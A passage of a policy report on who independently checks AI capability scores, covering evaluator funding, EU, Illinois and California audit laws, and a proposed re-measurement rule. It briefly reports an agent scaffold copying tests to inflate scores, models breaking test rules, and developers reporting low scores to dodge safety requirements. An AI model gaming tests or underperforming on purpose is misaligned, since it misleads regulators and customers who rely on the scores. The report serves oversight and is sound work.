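| ARC Prize | Donations, including from AI companies | Can refuse the data terms, but can't delay a result beyond 30 days after release | Selected models, one run per setting |
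| Epoch AI | Mostly grants, plus contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others | Early access; OpenAI can also stop others from seeing the problems it owns | Selected models, which need retesting after a repair |
| METR | Donations and some public money, but no payments from AI companies | Early access, and publication of conclusions that depend on confidential information | Two pre-release summaries in 2026 by early November |

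ARC Prize accepted money from five AI laboratories to develop ARC-AGI-3, but its rules give donors no influence over tests or publication and no special access to the hidden games. Staff with an interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about its models. The foundation's policy caps each run on the hidden games at $10,000, but the cheapest Astra run cost $17,332, so the foundation either broke its rule or made an exception without explaining it. A panel of academics reviews the methods but doesn't check individual results.

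Epoch received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, far more than it is likely to earn from any one client. Epoch insists on editorial independence in its contracts. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares.

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

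Funding has not solved the shortage of staff. METR lists about two dozen technical staff, excluding its leaders. Its founder explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it has to compete with AI laboratories for people who understand their safety research. OpenAI's launch table for Astra compares six models from three companies, but METR's list of posts includes a pre-release summary for only one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. The list also includes a pre-release summary for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR also spent the year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and testing the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents. That work may be more valuable than another benchmark score, but it leaves most new models without a pre-release summary.

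ARC Prize says it cannot test every model. It accepts commercial models only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, because it thinks companies with many customers are less likely to tune a model to one benchmark. Smaller developers can post scores on its community leaderboard, but ARC Prize does not normally verify those scores.

Access is harder to fix than staffing. Once a model is on sale, these three bodies can usually pay to use it like any other customer. Before release, when a warning would be most useful, they need the developer's permission and have no legal power to demand access. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed the same conditions in an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

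METR defends the arrangement. OpenAI agreed informally to look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR can also freely publish anything that depends only on public information. A developer would be unlikely to hand over a model's raw reasoning or reports of internal incidents without some promise of secrecy. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so it advises the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

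## Compulsory checks: what laws in the EU, Illinois and California require

METR needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Illinois will make large developers hire outside auditors from 2028, and California has begun to regulate the auditors. But none of these laws requires anyone other than the developer to re-run a test before a regulator or customer relies on the score.

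### Auditing a procedure and re-measuring a score

A compliance audit examines whether a company did what the law or its own policy required. For example, a company's safety policy might say that staff must test each new model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, and that a senior manager must approve the result. An auditor who finds the test record and the manager's signature can report full compliance, even if a bug in the test harness rejected correct answers and made the score too low.

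Someone who independently repeated the measurement would probably find the bug but would not learn whether the manager had signed. They would also miss some faults that company records might show, such as a developer running a test ten times and reporting only the best result.

Repeating a test is not enough either. Anyone who had re-run QuantFlow's agent Pilot with the company's own scaffold would have got much the same inflated score, because the scaffold would have copied the tests again. The evaluator also has to read the trajectories and, where possible, try tasks the developer has never seen.

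### The European Commission's power to test models

The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online copy of part of the AI Act, allows the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate one if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

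Neither ground depends on a developer publishing a score. The AI Office may check a score during an investigation but does not have to, and a developer can release a model without waiting for a check.

Once the European Commission decides to test a model, it can ask for far more access than METR gets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lists source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must make sure that technical restrictions do not seriously hamper the test.

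The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This would protect hidden questions. It would also remove the obstacle that kept ARC Prize from testing Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic would be unable to retain the prompts.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, usually after an open call for applicants. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Epoch AI's contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would count against it but not automatically rule it out. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but the Commission might ask about the free computing those companies give it. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission makes the decision.

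If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

The regulation has detailed rules for protecting business secrets but does not require the Commission to publish its test scores, so customers might never learn that a test had contradicted a company's launch post. The Commission does not seem to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, so it is unclear how much it will publish or how long a test will take.

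The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to requiring a check before release. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that carry systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if an early search found no qualified evaluator, in which case the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The developer chooses the evaluators, who do not have to repeat the tests whose scores it advertises.

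### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill had bipartisan support and passed the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Law firms describe it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York require companies to publish safety policies but not to have them audited (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

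The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 1 January 2028, developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

The section mainly covers a company's safety policy, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. The company must explain how it tests for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it does when a model has them. It must also publish summaries of its test results when it releases a new model. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and reports whether it substantially complied. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the change makes companies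 show that their safety processes work as intended.

The section does not require the auditor to run a model. The summaries must be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the Act does not require anyone to verify those claims. A company must also state to what extent outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and it could apparently comply by stating that none did.

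An auditor might still uncover a false score. The section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor can see all the materials reasonably needed for the job, which could include trajectories. However, the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so a developer that honestly overlooked a bug in its harness would probably have a defence. A developer that had disguised a setting, as OpenBlock did with OB-1, would have no such defence, but the ban would apply only if the score concerned catastrophic risk rather than, for example, ordinary software repair.

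The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must also have experience working with people who understand the safety of advanced models. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may first remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. An auditor can review a policy document under those conditions, but an evaluator who can't keep trajectories would find it hard to defend a disputed measurement.

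The Act gives private individuals no right to sue, so a rival or customer who discovers a false claim must persuade the state to act. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that large developers must let employees who assess or manage safety risks report concerns anonymously within the company, and must update them every month. An engineer in such a role who knew that a reported score was wrong could report it without waiting for the annual audit.

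### California: voluntary assessments and registered auditors

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. A state agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how they will qualify. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the agency must consider their technical skill and independence. The organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result, as in Illinois.

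These organisations could re-run a developer's tests, but the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes explicit that nobody has to hire one. Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The organisations must send the state an annual report on their methods, funding and governance, but they do not have to include the results of their assessments.

A developer has some reason to take part, because if someone sues over harm from its model, the law lets a court consider an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The original bill would have given a company immunity from civil lawsuits if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A certificate based on a gamed result might then have prevented people harmed by the model from getting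 compensation. A later version, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, provided for a commission on AI standards and for assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but legislators dropped both before the final vote.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. A company can still decline to be audited. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

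If AB 1405 uses the same definitions as SB 813, its ban on unregistered audits would not apply to someone who tests a public benchmark without pay, out of curiosity. In most cases, it also would not apply to METR when it measures what a model can do. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, and an auditor as someone who works on behalf of another party.

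### White House promises and outside evaluators

The federal government has relied on agreements. In 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House outside testing but did not specify who would do it or hold them to account, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

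Some companies have also invited outsiders to test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company could watch for sudden jumps in a score during training, as Poolside's staff did. But a company that invites them can limit what they see or end the arrangement.

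MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California next year while federal legislation remains stalled. If those states copy the existing laws, companies will face more audits of their procedures, but still no one will be required to re-measure an evaluation score.

| Instrument | Compliance audit | Re-measurement of a score |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission may investigate compliance | The Commission may test a model, but does not have to |
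| EU Code of Practice | Signatories assess their own compliance | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration for auditors | Not covered |
| Agreements with CAISI | Not their purpose | Tests before release, by agreement |

### Capability claims that reach policymakers

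Governments already use developers' scores. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired for a group of governments, was published in January 2025 with a late note on OpenAI's o3 model. The note cited OpenAI's results, described o3 as much stronger than earlier models on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and treated this as evidence that AI might keep advancing quickly or even speed up.

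OpenAI had not yet released o3, so outsiders could not repeat most of these tests. ARC Prize had independently run the abstract reasoning test and measured 75.7% within its normal spending limit. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different version of o3, which ARC Prize measured at 53% with a medium amount of reasoning. Both scores were sound, but the higher one came from a model that customers could not buy. A policymaker who wanted to know what people could do with o3 needed a new test of the released version.

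In Illinois, a developer's own test results will have legal consequences. Each large developer sets the level of ability at which it considers a model dangerous, tests its models against that level and describes the precautions that will follow. It must then follow this policy. A score below the level can therefore spare the developer some expensive precautions, although no outsider has to confirm the score.

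The EU also uses benchmarks when it decides which models carry systemic risk. The Commission could check a benchmark score under Article 92, but it does not have to before relying on it.

Lawmakers can use a measure such as computing power instead of scores, as Illinois does to decide which models its law covers. A faulty answer key can't affect that number. But the developer still has to count the operations, and a company that learns to build an equally capable model with less computing will not be covered.

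### A minimal rule for re-measurement

The existing laws contain most of what a stronger rule would need. A government agency that wanted to rely on a capability score could follow the procedure below.

| Element | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency intends to use a score to classify a model, to set or lift a safety requirement, or to buy a system |
| Who measures | An evaluator that the agency picks from an approved list |
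| Access | The version of the model that the decision concerns, the harness and scaffold, the settings and the original trajectories |
| Deadline | 30 days after the evaluator gets full access |
| Payment | The developer pays the agency a set fee, and the agency pays the evaluator whatever the result |
| Publication | Both scores, with the conditions of each test, the number of rejected attempts and the developer's reply |
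| Appeal | 21 days for the developer to reply, with the option of paying for one repeat by a second evaluator |

The check would be compulsory only when a public decision depended on the score. If the developer refused access, the agency would treat the claim as unproven. The requirement would not cover ordinary launch posts, so a company could still advertise any score it liked there, and it would still be up to unpaid specialists to challenge it.

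The evaluator would run the test under the developer's conditions, then under its own, and read trajectories from both runs. An agency considering GPT-6 Astra would have received both of the model's ARC-AGI-3 scores and an explanation of how the two harnesses differed.

The agency also needs to know how large a difference between two scores must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The formula for comparing FrontierMath's two groups of problems gives a cautious margin if the size of each group is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of attempts at each. For a score of 80% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the margin is about 12 percentage points with one attempt per task and about 5 with five. ForgeCode's score was about 10 points too high, so an evaluator who had blocked its downloads could have missed the difference with one attempt per task but would probably have noticed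 it with five. The true margin is usually smaller, because a model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others.

Anyone, including unpaid specialists, could send the agency evidence of a fault, and the agency would have to reopen the check if the evidence held up. The agency could ask for the same kinds of proof that a well-designed bounty requires, such as a reproduction script.

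### Delay, cost and the shortage of evaluators

The rule does not delay a release, but companies may complain that checks would hold up decisions. In the procedure above, measurement and the developer's reply take 51 days, and a repeat could add another 30, while a new model may lead the market for only a few weeks. A developer could start the process early by giving the evaluator access before release, as OpenAI did when ARC Prize tested Astra. In an emergency, the agency could act on the evidence it had and complete the check afterwards. The EU's interim measures work in much the same way.

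Large developers could afford the computing. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,000 at list prices, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which Illinois's audits begin. Two engineers working for three weeks at $100 an hour would add $24,000. A start-up bidding for a small government contract could not easily afford this, so the agency should pay for checks on smaller companies or accept a test on a sample of the tasks.

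The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, without measuring any models.

Finding evaluators may be harder than funding them. If six developers each released four models a year, and agencies relied on three scores per model, they would need 72 checks a year. At six person-weeks per check and 44 working weeks a year, that would occupy about ten people. METR has more technical staff than that and still leaves most new models without a pre-release summary. From 2028, Illinois's audits will need some of the same experts, and AI companies can offer them higher salaries. The rule would have to start with the few decisions where a wrong score could do the most harm, and expand as agencies trained more people. It should help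 that re-running an established harness takes less specialised knowledge than judging a company's whole safety policy.

### Capture, secrecy and outdated tests

Evaluators may come to depend on the companies they check. The proposed rule removes the developer's control over the choice of evaluator and the fee, but an evaluator may still hope for a job at the company. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. The longer ban would be better for re-measurement, although it could discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming evaluators. Publishing the evidence also helps, because outsiders can then question a lenient result.

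Developers also have secrets to protect, such as prompts and unreleased models. Under the EU's rules, evaluators can have deep access if they accept strict confidentiality duties. The evaluator could store the full trajectories securely for the appeal and publish a sample, as CAISI recommends for hidden tests. Some material would remain secret, so the public would have to trust the evaluator more than it has to trust OpenZeppelin's line-by-line account of the flaws in EVMbench.

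A law that named particular benchmarks would soon be out of date. If a 2024 statute had named SWE-bench Verified, companies might still have to report scores on it, even though OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. The proposed rule instead applies to whatever score an agency plans to use. The evaluator would also report known faults in the test, and the agency could reject a score from a benchmark with too many. Re-running the original FrontierMath could have confirmed a developer's score without revealing that 42% of the problems were faulty. Finding such faults requires checking the answer key, which takes longer than running the test and probably would not fit into 30 days.

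### Results that are too low

A developer may benefit from a low score when a high one would bring extra safety requirements. A different scaffold or a lower reasoning setting can take tens of points off a model's score, as happened in Buchanan's comparison of scaffolds and ARC Prize's tests of Astra. The developer could report the lower score accurately and let readers assume that the model could do no better.

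Unpaid specialists are less likely to catch a score that is too low than one that is too high. Competitors gain from showing that a rival's score is too high, but have little to gain from showing that its model is better than advertised. Customers may notice that a model does more than they expected, but they will not usually see that as a fault to report. The developer may also be the only one with access to a version without safety restrictions, which an evaluator would need to measure the model's most dangerous abilities.

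When a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, re-running the test under the developer's conditions would only confirm the low score. The evaluator should instead try to get the highest score it can within a fixed budget, using good tools, enough time and the highest reasoning setting. It should also report what the score would be if attempts that broke the test's rules counted as successes. Whether to count them made a large difference to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure is fairer for an advertisement, but a regulator deciding on safety precautions needs to see both, because a model that breaks the rules in a test may also break them when someone uses it.
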